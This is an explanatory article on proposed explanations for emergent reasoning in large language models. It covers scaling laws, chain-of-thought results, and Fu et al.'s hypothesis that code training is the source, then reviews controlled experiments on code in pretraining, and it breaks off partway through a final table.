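# Why Reasoning Emerges in Large Language Models: The Proposed Explanations, Including Those of Fu et al.

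## What emergent abilities are and what an explanation must account for

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. In the early 2020s, researchers compared small models with large ones. Certain abilities, above all solving problems that take several steps of reasoning, seemed to be missing from the small models and present in the large ones. The researchers called these abilities emergent. People still disagree about why this pattern arises, partly because they have meant different things by "why".

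### Training, scale and scaling laws

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run a very large amount of text through the model, and the backpropagation algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its introduction to the subject that programmers specify how the network learns but not how it should produce any given result. They find out what a model can do by testing it afterwards. Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training is all later training, mainly instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions, with good answers attached) and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters to make highly rated outputs more likely.

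Progress in pretraining has a natural measure, the loss. If the model gave the actual next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p: about 1.39 for p = 1/4, about 0.69 for p = 1/2, and zero for certainty. The average over a large body of unseen text is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. It falls very regularly with scale, meaning the size of the training run in parameters, training text or total computation. Writing C for computation and L for loss, the relation is roughly

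L = a · C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to the runs they already have. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same factor. An equation of this kind is a scaling law. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare the three components of scale to the ingredients of a chemical reaction: the loss improves in proportion if all of them grow together, and a shortage of one limits the gain. So a developer can say with some confidence what loss an expensive run will reach before paying for it. What the resulting model will be able to do is much harder to say.

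### Prompting, and reasoning in writing

Testers mostly use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, to find out what a base model can do. They put each question in a prompt, the text that the model continues. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made few-shot prompting a standard method. The tester places some solved examples before the new question, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. With one example the method is called one-shot, and with only an instruction it is called zero-shot.

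Brown and colleagues gave the same tests to eight models they had trained, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size, but arithmetic was different. With few-shot prompting, the four smallest models got between 2% and 4.5% of two-digit additions right. The model with 6.7 billion parameters got 11.9%, the one with 13 billion got 55.5%, and the largest got 100%. For three-digit addition, Ganguli and colleagues report under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

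Such a jump is compatible with a smooth scaling law. Three-digit sums are a tiny fraction of everything a model predicts, so performance on them can change quickly while the overall loss hardly moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which varies far more from day to day than seasonal averages do.

Reasoning problems were harder for models than sums, and for a while larger models helped little. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include the working as well as the answer, changed this. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the technique with a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The solved example before the question concerns a man with five tennis balls who buys two cans of three. When that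 example gave only its answer, 11, the model replied with just a number, 27, which is wrong. When the example also showed that two cans of three make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the same model, given the same question, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

They then tried the technique on GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems that take several steps, with eight hand-written examples. These are the percentages of problems solved by two families of Google models:

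| Model and parameters | Answer-only prompting | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA, 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Writing out their reasoning lowered the small models' scores compared with answering directly. Wei and colleagues described the steps these models wrote as "fluent but illogical".

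### The definition and its thresholds

Jason Wei was also the lead author of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which gave the phenomenon its usual name. The paper collected cases like these from earlier work and defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. It argued that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above chance, which is close to zero for a sum and 25% for a question with four options.

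CSET points out that Wei and colleagues' one-line definition of emergence leaves out suddenness, although they plainly require it. For instance, they did not count GPT-3's record on a trivia benchmark as a clear case of emergence, because scores had risen smoothly and predictably with model size.

In the paper, scale mostly means training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Three-digit addition and subtraction emerged in GPT-3 at about 2·10^22 operations and 13 billion parameters. Chain of thought on word problems emerged in LaMDA at about 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters. Other thresholds varied widely. Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences required PaLM's 540 billion parameters and 2.5·10^24 operations. A form of step-by-step working for eight-digit addition began to help at 40 million parameters and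 9·10^19 operations.

These thresholds mark where performance starts to rise, not where a model becomes good at a task. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got about 8% of three-digit additions right, and the 68-billion-parameter version of LaMDA solved 8.2% of GSM8K problems.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey competing definitions of emergence in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and find that academic work uses Wei and colleagues' definition most often. They favour a stricter test, taken from David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, under which an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compact mechanism inside the network explains it, regardless of the shape of the benchmark curve. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have not yet been tested by that standard.

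### Two pairs that are easy to run together

Wei and colleagues' list includes both abilities and techniques. Adding three-digit numbers is an ability, while chain-of-thought prompting is a technique that a tester applies to a model. They call a technique emergent if it brings no benefit, or does harm, until the model is large enough. They list instruction tuning for the same reason. In one early study, it lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them only at around 100 billion.

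The difference matters for reasoning in particular, because the claim that "reasoning emerges at 68 billion parameters" rests on a comparison between two ways of prompting. At that size, LaMDA's score with written steps has overtaken its score without them, by 2.5 percentage points. That could happen because the model has acquired some ability to reason, or because several simpler abilities, such as arithmetic and staying on topic, have become reliable enough for it to write out a chain of steps without going wrong partway. The chain-of-thought paper leans towards a mixture of abilities of this kind.

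The other pair concerns the horizontal axis. Nearly all of the 2022 curves compare different models after each has finished training. But abilities can also appear abruptly while a single model trains. According to the Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the original GPT of 2018 already showed this when its skill at telling positive from negative sentences jumped partway through pretraining. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the same effect in saved copies of small models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models made this jump earlier on average, and some runs of the smaller models never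 made it.

A sudden improvement during training may well produce a sudden improvement across model sizes. A curve across sizes shows only each model's score at the end of training. If larger models make the jump sooner, and every run stops after the same number of steps, smaller models will tend to stop before they make it. The curve will then show a threshold in size, even though the jump happened during training. It is unclear whether this happened with multi-step reasoning, since the tasks in these experiments were far simpler than word problems and the largest model had 410 million parameters.

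### What needs explaining

There are three facts to explain, and a proposal can succeed with one and fail with another. The models' performance is flat at small scale. GPT-3 models barely improved at three-digit addition between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a roughly fiftyfold range, even though their loss kept falling. Chain of thought actually lowered LaMDA's scores at 420 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and a good explanation should account for why the extra words made the results worse.

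Then performance rises substantially. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 4.1% at 8 billion parameters to 29.9% at 62 billion. The published curves have few points, so it is hard to judge how sharp such a rise is. GPT-3, for example, has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a rise that looks vertical may have been spread over that whole range.

People also failed to predict these abilities. On the test of word meanings, GPT-3 was at chance in the one-shot setting even at full size. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's architecture or its training objective and suggested building a different kind of model, but PaLM later passed the test without those changes, just by being bigger. Professional forecasts were little better at first. CSET describes a competition in which researchers in 2021 badly underestimated the benchmark scores of 2022, though their forecasts for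 2023 were much closer.

Of the three, this failure has held up least well. The method that failed was extrapolating from small models' benchmark scores, and other methods may do better. *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities* (2023) reports a forecast, made before training, of how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code. The forecast was off by 0.05%. This is only one task at a modest size, but it suggests that abilities seemed unpredictable in 2022 as much because of the forecasting methods of the time as because of the models themselves.

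Wei and colleagues thought that there were "few compelling explanations" for emergence and tentatively offered some candidates. One was that a problem requiring a number of sequential steps may need a model with at least about as many layers, the stages of processing that text passes through in turn. Another was that a model with more parameters and more training can memorise more facts, which would help on questions about the world. The last was that a score that credits only a perfect final answer can hide gradual improvement. Others have since pressed this objection so strongly that a recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), presents the suddenness itself as contested.

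The GPT-3 curves can't show whether improvement comes from depth or capacity, because the deeper models are also wider. The largest model has 96 layers to the smallest's 12 and is sixteen times as wide.

### Where an ability comes from, and why its curve bends

The original thresholds no longer hold. Models much smaller than the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA now reason through word problems far better than it did. Wei and colleagues expected this and said that better data, architectures or training might give smaller models the same abilities. They already knew that PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, despite using less training computation. Instruction tuning, which had seemed to need 68 billion parameters, soon worked in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. *Understanding Emergent Abilities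 of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) listed the good performance of smaller models among the reasons to doubt that emergent abilities belong only to large models, and proposed pretraining loss as a better measure than size. An explanation should therefore not treat 68 billion parameters, or 10^23 operations, as a fixed threshold.

The moving thresholds also show that the question of why reasoning emerges is ambiguous. It can mean which texts or which stage of training gave the model the ability, or why scores stay flat and then climb as model size increases, even when all the models have had the same training. PaLM at 62 billion parameters solved more than three times as many GSM8K problems with chain of thought as LaMDA did at 68 billion. PaLM had used about twice the computation, and its training text contained more code and more languages. Those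 differences bear on the first question and may explain why PaLM's scores began to climb at a smaller size, but they don't explain why either model's scores stayed flat before climbing.

The two questions need different experiments. To find a source, researchers keep the model's size fixed and change its training data. To explain the shape, they keep the training data fixed and change the model's size, the length of training or the scoring method. Most of the 2022 curves follow one family of models, such as GPT-3 or LaMDA, from small to large, so they are evidence about the shape. A comparison between families, such as PaLM against LaMDA, varies many things at once and can't isolate a source. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested PaLM's differences from earlier models one by one, because the computation would have cost too much.

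Yao Fu and colleagues published two proposals within weeks of each other, one about the source of emergent abilities and the other about the shape of their improvement with model size. The first, an essay that Fu and two co-authors published in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, aims to take the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models one at a time and "trace them to their sources" in the training. The second, *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023), found that small models specialized in mathematical reasoning alone improved steadily with size instead of staying flat at first. Fu and colleagues concluded that chain of thought might not be an emergent ability after all.

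## Training on code as the source of reasoning: the first Fu et al. proposal

Yao Fu was a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh when he co-wrote an essay on emergent abilities, dated 20 November 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Fu, Khot and Peng (2022) asked whether researchers should switch from fine-tuning small models, then the normal way to get good results on a task, to prompting large ones. They wanted explicit reasons to switch because large models were expensive, hard to access and possibly no better. They looked for those reasons in complex reasoning, reasoning with knowledge, and robustness to questions unlike those in training. They estimated that a model needs about 62 billion parameters before chain-of-thought prompting beats answer-only prompting. They also thought size alone could not explain the ability to benefit from chain of thought, since some models as big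 as GPT-3 seemed to lack it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT ten days later. On 11 December the same three authors published *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, an essay on the sources of the GPT-3.5 models' abilities. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) suggested that multi-step reasoning was probably "a magical side product of training on code".

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Outsiders knew little about how these models were related. OpenAI sold access to them under names such as davinci and text-davinci-002, and people used the latter for some time before an index of models revealed that it was no longer GPT-3 and belonged to a newer series, GPT-3.5. OpenAI said that it had trained this series on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. It did not disclose the proportions. Fu and colleagues pieced the sequence together from OpenAI's papers and documentation and from other people's tests:

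| Model | Date | Training, as reconstructed | Main change in abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (the original GPT-3) | 2020 | Pretraining on 300 billion tokens | Fluent text, world knowledge, learning from examples in the prompt |
| code-cushman-001 (an early Codex model) | 2021 | Tuning a 12-billion-parameter relative of GPT-3 on code | Writing and understanding code |
| text-davinci-001 | by March 2022 | Instruction tuning | Following instructions, handling unfamiliar tasks |
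| code-davinci-002 | April to July 2022 | Text and code, perhaps with instruction tuning | Much better code, strong chain of thought |
| text-davinci-002 | May to June 2022 | Instruction tuning of code-davinci-002 | Better without examples in the prompt, worse at using them, some loss of reasoning |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Reinforcement learning from human ratings | More detailed answers, better use of examples again |
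| ChatGPT | November 2022 | The same, on dialogue | Conversation, refusing questions beyond its knowledge |

Most of these assignments are easy to accept. Fluent text comes from training a model to predict text, and knowledge of the world comes from the 300 billion training tokens ("or where else it could be", as Fu et al. put it). They could not find a source for the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but guessed that it arises because pretraining often presents several instances of the same task one after another.

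Fu et al. considered code-davinci-002, despite its name, the most capable GPT-3.5 model for ordinary language. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 directly from it, so these two models give the cleanest comparison in the sequence. Reasoning was already strong in code-davinci-002 and somewhat worse in text-davinci-002, which rules out the instruction tuning between them as the source, but not any earlier rounds. The essay describes code-davinci-002 as instruction-tuned in one place and as the base model in another. OpenAI's documentation also called it the base model.

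Fu and colleagues graded their claims by the strength of the evidence. They classed the claim that instruction tuning on many kinds of task lets a model handle tasks it has never seen as a conclusion, backed by at least four papers. They called the claim that GPT-3.5 came from a different base model from GPT-3 only an educated guess. The claim about code ranked between these two, as "a hypothesis we tend to believe", which meant that the evidence was positive but not strong enough. The essay's summary table also puts "(why?)" after the entry for complex reasoning.

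### The case for code

The argument is mainly a comparison of four models. GPT-3, which had neither instruction tuning nor deliberate training on code, was poor at chain-of-thought reasoning. So was text-davinci-001, which had only instruction tuning. Both code-davinci-002, which was trained on code, and text-davinci-002, which had code training and instruction tuning, reasoned well. Good reasoning therefore correlated with training on code but not with instruction tuning, which left training on code as the "number one suspect".

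The essay's claim that the initial GPT-3 "cannot do chain-of-thought" is too strong. The first version of the chain-of-thought paper, which the essay cites, contradicts it. In that version, Wei and colleagues tried the method on davinci and reported that it beat answer-only prompting "by a large margin on all tasks". They judged the results comparable to those of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, whose score on MultiArith, another set of multi-step word problems, rose from 7.6% to 45.0% in the same experiments.

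GPT-3 was also trained on some code. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) notes that GPT-3 could write simple programs, although OpenAI had not specifically trained it to. A large web crawl includes programming tutorials and forum answers. Comparing GPT-3 with code-davinci-002 therefore means comparing a model trained on less code with one trained on more, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how much code was used for either.

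Fu and colleagues first wrote that text-davinci-001 could not do chain of thought. After a correction from Denny Zhou, a co-author of the chain-of-thought paper, they now say that it can, though with significantly worse performance. It may even have been better at it than plain GPT-3, or davinci. Wei and colleagues tested models on a toy task of joining the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". With chain of thought, davinci got 28.4% of these right and a model they call text-davinci got 55.8%. That model was presumably text-davinci-001, since the paper came out before text-davinci-002. One toy task is weak evidence, but instruction tuning seems to have helped chain of thought here before OpenAI deliberately added code.

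These corrections still leave a large improvement to explain, from weak chain of thought in GPT-3 to strong chain of thought in GPT-3.5. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, without any solved examples, raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%.

The case for code is an argument by elimination, which works only if it considers all the possible causes, and the essay later suggests others. Fu and colleagues argue that code-davinci-002 very probably did not start from davinci at all. GPT-3's web text ended in 2019, while the training data for code-davinci-002 ran into 2021. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, and code-davinci-002 could take in 8,192. Further tuning could not easily produce this longer window, because GPT models of that period learned a separate set of numbers for each position in the text. A model trained on 2,048 positions has learned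 nothing about position 2,049, and extending it past that point without more training does serious damage. A new base model would account for the longer window. Fu and colleagues add that OpenAI may have used a sparse mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network is used for each token, so that a model can have many more parameters for the same computation.

If Fu et al. are right about the new base model, text-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002 may differ in size, context length, and the amount and recency of their training text, as well as in their training on code. Any of these differences might have improved reasoning. The more convincing the guess about the base model is, the less we can learn about the effect of code by comparing the two models.

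The figures for the quantity of code don't help much. Fu et al. compare the 159 gigabytes of code reported in OpenAI's Codex paper with the 570 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-3, a ratio of about 28%. But those 159 gigabytes were used to train the original 12-billion-parameter Codex, and the amount of code used for code-davinci-002 was not publicly known.

PaLM, a model from another company, fits the hypothesis. Its training text contained some code (5% in one passage of the essay, 8% in another), and its large versions do chain of thought well. However, the largest PaLM also had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. BLOOM fits less well. This openly released model had 176 billion parameters and its training data included code in 13 programming languages, yet the essay lists it among the models that were "not so strong". Fu and colleagues write that they do not know why. Size and some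 code are evidently not enough together, although BLOOM may have had some other defect that hid the benefit of its code.

The best evidence in the essay comes from a small model. In HELM, a very large comparison in which Percy Liang and colleagues gave many language models the same tests, models trained on code did well on language reasoning tasks. One of them was code-cushman-001, which has only 12 billion parameters. According to Fu and colleagues, text-davinci-001 sometimes reasoned worse than this model, and size can't explain that because text-davinci-001 is larger. Overall quality can't explain it either, since the code model could arguably reason but was poor at ordinary text, and text-davinci-001 was the reverse.

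*StarCoder* (2023) later reported a similar result. On HELM's reasoning tasks that don't involve coding, StarCoderBase, an open model for writing code, generally did substantially better than every other model with released weights, and often as well as much larger models. Here too the models differed in many ways besides code, and the developers only "speculate" that the mixture of code and ordinary language caused the result.

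The items in the essay provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Fu et al. count code-davinci-002 twice, once because it can do chain of thought and again because it had the best results on GSM8K at the time, in their own group's experiments. A later wording, quoted in the Interconnects newsletter article *Code*, adds that GitHub's programming assistant Copilot can do chain of thought and "supposedly" runs on a 12-billion-parameter model. That model was quite possibly a close relative of code-cushman-001. Without the repeats, the evidence comes from a handful of related OpenAI models and one family from Google. Interconnects called the evidence circumstantial, which seems right, though it is enough to make code worth testing.

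### How code might teach reasoning

Fu and colleagues' intuition about the mechanism was that writing a program as a procedure resembles solving a problem step by step. A program that works out the cost of a party might count the guests, multiply by the price of a meal and then subtract a discount, with each later line using an earlier result. They also compared object-oriented programming, in which the programmer divides a program into parts with their own data and operations, to breaking a complicated task into simpler ones. A model that learns to predict a great deal of such text gets practice in putting steps into a workable order.

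Code resembles a chain of thought imperfectly, because a program normally contains the steps without their results. A line of code that multiplies the number of guests by the price does not contain the product, which a chain of thought has to give correctly. Pure code (standalone programs) might therefore teach planning without teaching much calculation. A code-text mixture, such as a notebook or a question-and-answer page where people explain what their code does, often includes the output and the reasons too. The essay treats both as "code", but a model might learn rather different things from each.

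Models' mistakes offer another way to check the intuition. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. In 22% of them the model left out a single step, in 16% it put a wrong number into otherwise sound reasoning, and in 8% it made only an arithmetic error. The remaining 54% needed substantial repair, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the problem. For example, given 110 coins with 30 more gold than silver, it subtracted 30 from 110 and answered that there were 80 silver coins. If code mostly teaches orderly procedure, it should help more with missing steps than with misunderstandings like this one. Comparing the mistakes of models trained with and without code would test this, but the essay gives only overall scores.

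Peter Liu, a researcher at Google Brain, suggested to Fu and colleagues that training on code might have a different benefit. Predicting the next word of ordinary prose is usually "very local", because the last sentence or two supply most of the information required. In a program, predicting a closing bracket requires tracking which brackets are still open, and predicting how a function will be used may require going back to a definition hundreds of lines earlier. Fu and colleagues added that code might also help a model represent hierarchies, because in object-oriented programs one class of objects can inherit the properties of another. They left both ideas for future work.

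The essay presents this long-range dependency as a further possible effect of code, separate from chain of thought. Interconnects links the two, on the grounds that a story can work if it is consistent with the last few sentences, while a program fails unless it exactly matches the definitions at the top of the file. Solving a word problem does involve looking back at the numbers in the question and at earlier results, but the distances are short. A primary-school problem and its worked solution take up about a paragraph, and GPT-3's context window already held 2,048 tokens. It is hard to see why practice at much longer distances would be what GPT-3 lacked, unless it makes looking back more accurate at every distance.

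### Why code does not explain the threshold

Even if models do learn to reason from code, that would not explain why scores stay flat among small models and then climb, because small and large models in the same family learn from the same text. All three sizes of PaLM were trained on the same share of code, yet writing out the steps lowered the smallest model's GSM8K score and raised the scores of the other two.

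LaMDA is a harder case because the contents of its training text are less clear. Wei and colleagues describe a mixture of web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, with no mention of code. On that description, LaMDA looks like a counterexample, since it learned chain of thought without deliberate training on code. However, Google's fuller account of LaMDA reportedly also lists pages from programming sites, including question-and-answer pages. If so, LaMDA is no longer a counterexample, but it poses the same problem as PaLM, because all five versions trained on those pages and only the two largest benefited from chain of thought on GSM8K.

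Small models could fail even when the prompt showed them the right procedure. In the task of joining the last letters of the words in a name, the solved examples spell out the whole method, and the model only has to repeat it with a new name. Wei and colleagues found that small versions of LaMDA still could not do this. The 68-billion-parameter version improved considerably with the worked examples when the new names had two words, like those in the examples, but only the 137-billion-parameter version could extend the method to names of three or four words. So it seems unlikely that the small models lacked only examples of step-by-step work.

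A defender of the code hypothesis could answer that training on code lowers the model size at which reasoning emerges. This is a reasonable reading of the HELM result, in which a 12-billion-parameter model reasoned well, and it would fit with PaLM's scores starting to climb at a smaller size than LaMDA's. But it would still leave unexplained why scores start to climb at a certain size at all, and the essay doesn't offer another explanation for that.

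### A hypothesis that others took for a finding

Fu and colleagues called all of their observations correlations and wrote that there was "still no hard evidence showing training on code is absolutely the reason". Some later authors left out this caveat. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* says that GPT-3 had no training on code "and hence, it lacks complex reasoning abilities". It also describes code-davinci-002 as GPT-3 with further training on code, a lineage that Fu and colleagues thought unlikely. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) is more careful, calling the link with code one of the most popular theories and the source of chain of thought "less clear and still elusive".

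Fu et al. proposed a better comparison, between code-cushman-001 and two Google models, T5 and FlanT5. All three have 11 or 12 billion parameters and were trained on similar web text. Code-cushman-001 was also trained on code, FlanT5 had instruction tuning, and T5 had neither. But code-cushman-001 and T5 would still have differed in more than code. T5 was trained to fill in gaps using the text on both sides, while code-cushman-001 was trained to predict the next token from the text before it.

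People outside OpenAI can no longer repeat the original comparison. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that davinci and the three text-davinci models would stop being available on 4 January 2024. Later work, such as *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), still cites the essay, but anyone who wants to test the essay's hypothesis now has to train models with and without code and compare them.

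## What controlled experiments show about code and reasoning

Several research groups have compared language models trained on different amounts of code. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that code in the training data improved reasoning somewhat, while a larger one in 2026 found that models did better at mathematics when standalone programs were left out. Much of this apparent conflict comes from what each group counted as code and what text it used in its place.

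### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

Anyone who gives a model more code has to decide what happens to the rest of its training data. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tried both options. In their competitive setting, the total amount of data stays fixed and code takes the place of ordinary text. In their additive setting, the text stays fixed and the code comes on top. If m is the share of code and N_lang is the number of tokens of ordinary text, the additive total is

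N_total = N_lang / (1 − m)

The experiments started from 132 billion tokens of text. In the competitive setting, code replaced some of that text, so a model with 50% code trained on 66 billion tokens of each. In the additive setting, all the text remained, so a model with 50% code trained on 132 billion tokens of each.

Neither design isolates the effect of code perfectly. A competitive model may get worse at a task because it saw less text, and an additive model may get better because it trained for longer. To control for the longer training, Petty and colleagues also trained text-only models on the same total number of tokens as the additive ones. They trained every mixture from five seeds (random starting points) to see how much results varied by chance. Their models were small, at 374 million parameters.

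An earlier comparison lacked these controls. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, took two existing Chinese language models, PanGu with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, which had trained on text alone. They then trained a new 2.6-billion-parameter model on similar text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python. Petty and colleagues point out that the new model had about 42 billion tokens of training data, against 26.5 billion for the text-only models. It also used a different vocabulary, with 130,044 tokens instead of 40,000. These are the percentages of questions each model got right:

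| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.36 | 45.45 | 40.90 |
| Legal examination | 27.00 | 27.00 | 28.70 |
| Science | 45.93 | 45.18 | 46.06 |
| Analogies | 32.24 | 35.52 | 36.12 |

Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining "can significantly enhance" general reasoning, but the table doesn't support a claim that strong. The logic scores match 8, 10 and 9 right answers out of 22, so the code model's lead over the text-only model of the same size may be a single question. In science the lead is 0.13 percentage points. The code model did beat the 13-billion-parameter model on three of the four tests, but on two of those three the bigger model was no better than the small text-only one. Adding code during instruction tuning instead raised the small model's scores in logic and law but lowered them in science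 and analogies.

### How much code, and for which tasks

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. One experiment used the competitive design, training six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data. The model with 25% code was the best at natural-language reasoning, scoring 3.4% higher than the model with none (for example, 51.7 instead of 50). Reasoning held up until code reached 75% of the data and then dropped quickly, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the one with none. World knowledge declined from the start, falling 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

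The order of training mattered more than the proportion of code. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text beat a text-only model by 8.8% on reasoning. A model trained on half code and half text throughout beat it by only 3.2%, although it had seen nearly as much code in total. Code also helped in a short final phase on high-quality data, where reasoning improved by 3.6% with 20% code and did not improve without code. So a best percentage of code, such as 25%, holds only for a particular way of training.

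These gains are in a different kind of reasoning from the one Fu and colleagues were trying to explain. The eleven benchmarks included answering questions about a passage, completing sentences, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For the 470-million-parameter models, Aryabumi and colleagues also left out any benchmark on which one of the models scored no better than chance. That is a sensible way to compare small models, but it removes the tasks on which their curves are flat. The experiment therefore can't show whether code makes those curves start rising sooner.

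Petty and colleagues also used small models, but they tested a wider range of tasks and found that code helps with some and hurts with others. It helped most when the answer had a formal structure. In one test, the model turns a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula. The hard cases use familiar pieces in new arrangements. For example, a phrase like "on the mat" is attached to the subject when the model has only seen it attached to the object. On the hard cases in the simpler of two formula notations, the fitted trend for competitive mixtures, in which code replaces other data, was a rise of 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code, though the mixtures tested stopped at 90% code. The trend for additive mixtures, in which code is added to the other data, was similar, at 16.5 points.

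Petty and colleagues found that models trained on more code were better at putting the right words in the right places in these formulas. Learning to balance brackets, which the formulas require, does not explain the improvement, because the share of answers with balanced brackets hardly changed.

Multiple-choice arithmetic also improved, especially with longer numbers. In the competitive setting, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to decline. But the models got worse at rewording English sentences, working out what an indirect reply implies, and answering general knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. The same losses appeared in the additive setting, where every model had the full 132 billion tokens of text, so missing text can't fully explain them.

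Training on code made results vary more across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tests. Some tasks improved more than chance would explain (p = 0.006 for the upper quartile), but the average change was not statistically significant. Petty and colleagues base their description of code as "on balance helpful" on the tasks that benefited most.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine data mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code and reports a similar split. Models trained on more code tended to score higher on science exam questions and social reasoning but lower on physical common sense, perhaps because programs contain few descriptions of physical objects. The paper also warns that mixture results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

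### Pure code and code-text mixtures

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the experiment that seems to contradict the others. They separated pure code from code-text mixtures such as notebooks, and stripped the comments from the programs, which came mostly from GitHub. They then removed the pure code from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, left the mixtures in, and sampled proportionally more of everything else to keep the length of training the same.

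The models with pure code were much better at programming but worse at mathematics. Their mathematics scores were 14.38% lower on average than those of the models without it. They scored 22.64% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.4% higher on GSM8K. All three figures are relative changes. The full corpus has 10 trillion tokens, but the models probably trained on far fewer. The paper describes runs of 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each, which comes to a few hundred billion tokens at a typical sequence length.

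Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with four smaller models, two dense networks and two mixtures of experts. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with and without pure code in its training data. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, and OlympiadBench has problems at the level of mathematical olympiads.

| Model | GSM8K, with / without | MATH-500, with / without | OlympiadBench, with / without |
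|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 billion | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 |
| Dense, 5 billion | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |

All four smaller models did better on MATH-500 without pure code. On OlympiadBench, all four did worse without it, even though pure code had lowered the main model's score there by 47.16%. Zhao and colleagues say the smaller models confirm their results, but the scores on OlympiadBench, which has the hardest problems, do not. They report only one score for each mixture and don't measure how much scores vary between seeds, so it is hard to tell which differences are real. Some of the averages printed for the 16-expert and 32-expert models are identical although the individual scores differ, so the individual scores are safer to rely on.

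The 14.38% is also hard to interpret because, when Zhao and colleagues removed the programs, more mathematics and code-text mixtures filled part of the gap. They say that giving more of the budget to code leaves less for mathematical data. Removing mathematical data cut the 32-expert model's GSM8K score from 54.6% to 25.3% and its MATH-500 score from 26.4% to 7.0%. The experiment shows that a token of pure code is less useful for learning mathematics than an average token from the rest of this corpus, but it doesn't show that programs damage a model's ability to reason.

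The models without code in the other experiments had a much poorer diet:

| Experiment | What counted as code | What the models got instead |
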